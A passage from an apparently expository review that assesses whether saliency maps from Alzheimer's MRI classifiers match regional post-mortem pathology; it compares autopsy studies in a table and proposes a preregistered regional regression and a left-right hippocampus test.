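Within each column, people with more tangles have higher values, and the correlation is perfect. Yet in all three people the map is brightest in the frontal cortex, which has the fewest tangles. A correlation like this can come entirely from the whole-brain score, even when the map ranks the regions wrongly, as it does here. Qiu and colleagues also report that pathology was more frequent in the regions their map highlighted. That is the relevant comparison, but they assessed it qualitatively and illustrated it with one person.

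*Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* (2022) compares a network's dementia score and maps with pathology in a larger sample, with 110 autopsies. The score differed significantly between grades of pathology. Based on the published statistics, tangle grade accounts for about 25% of the variation in the score, amyloid spread for 18% and plaque density for 13%. The maps used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The SHAP values correlated with the pathologists' regional grades, most strongly in the temporal lobe, amygdala, hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus.

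That is the best regional evidence among these studies, but it has two weaknesses. The paper gives a correlation for each region and type of pathology, and a whole-brain score appears able to produce such correlations. The SHAP values also correlated with how much shrinkage neuroradiologists saw in each region, so the maps may track tissue loss from any cause, and tangles only to the extent that they accompany it.

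The network also had to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from other dementias. Hippocampal SHAP values were positive for Alzheimer's patients and negative for those with other dementias, which the paper interprets as a sign that hippocampal atrophy is proportional to Alzheimer's disease as the cause. But the groups were based on clinical diagnoses, and doctors would probably have put many patients with LATE-NC in the Alzheimer's group. The SHAP values would look much the same in that case.

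*Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a network's highlighted regions and post-mortem findings. During training, saliency maps made in advance directed the network towards certain regions. Because these maps partly determined which regions were highlighted, the correlation is less informative about what a network finds by itself.

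### Combining the missing pieces

The studies with autopsies each have some of what a test of the pathology claim needs.

| Study | Autopsies | What the researchers compared with pathology | Scan to death | TDP-43 compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vemuri and colleagues | 101 | Whole-brain score | Up to 4 years | No |
| Frenzel and colleagues | 805 | Whole-brain score | Median 4.6 years | In 472 people |
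| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 950 | Whole-brain predictions | Median 4.3 years in the test set | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | 11 | Regional map | Scans chosen by date of diagnosis | No |
| *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment* | 110 | Score and regional map | Up to 2 years | No |
| *Grant Report on PREDICT-ADFTD* | 42 | Local shape of the hippocampus | Mean 2.7 years | Yes |

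The two studies that compared a map with regional pathology did not include TDP-43. The PREDICT-ADFTD analysis included it, but tested the anatomy itself rather than a classifier's map.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no general fall in accuracy when the interval between scan and death exceeded 4.3 years, although a long interval should weaken the comparison. Accuracy for sclerosis rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The researchers take these results as a sign that the model is robust. However, the model also received each person's age and genes, and genes stay the same however long the interval is. A regional map depends on the state of the tissue at the time of the scan, so researchers would do better to scan people in their last year of life or, as Wesseling and colleagues did, just after death.

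They would then fix the network and the mapping method, preferably one that has passed tests with a known answer, and publish each person's regional values before pathologists examine the tissue. This prevents anyone from choosing the method or threshold that happens to fit. Pathologists would measure tau, amyloid, TDP-43 and alpha-synuclein in the same regions, including some that Alzheimer's disease usually spares. The analysis could use an equation such as

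mᵢⱼ = pᵢ + rⱼ + β₁·tauᵢⱼ + β₂·TDPᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the map's value for person i in region j, and eᵢⱼ is the error. The other two proteins would get terms of their own. The term pᵢ absorbs a person's overall level, and with it the whole-brain score. The term rⱼ absorbs the usual brightness of a region, so a map that always highlights the hippocampus gets no credit for doing so. In the table of invented numbers, these two terms would explain the map completely and leave nothing for tau. A positive β₁ would mean that the map is brighter where a person has more tau than one would expect for that person and that region. Researchers should repeat the analysis with plain regional volumes in place of the map, because if the volumes do equally well, the network's map has added nothing.

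An even simpler test compares the left and right hippocampus of the same person, since age, scanner and diagnosis are the same for both. For everyone whose map is clearly brighter on one side, researchers would predict more tau on that side. With 30 such people, guessing would be right about 15 times, and 21 or more correct predictions would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Pathologists would have to measure tau and TDP-43 in both hemispheres, and many autopsy studies examine only one. If the brighter side has more TDP-43 but no more tau, the map is highlighting damage from a disease other than Alzheimer's.
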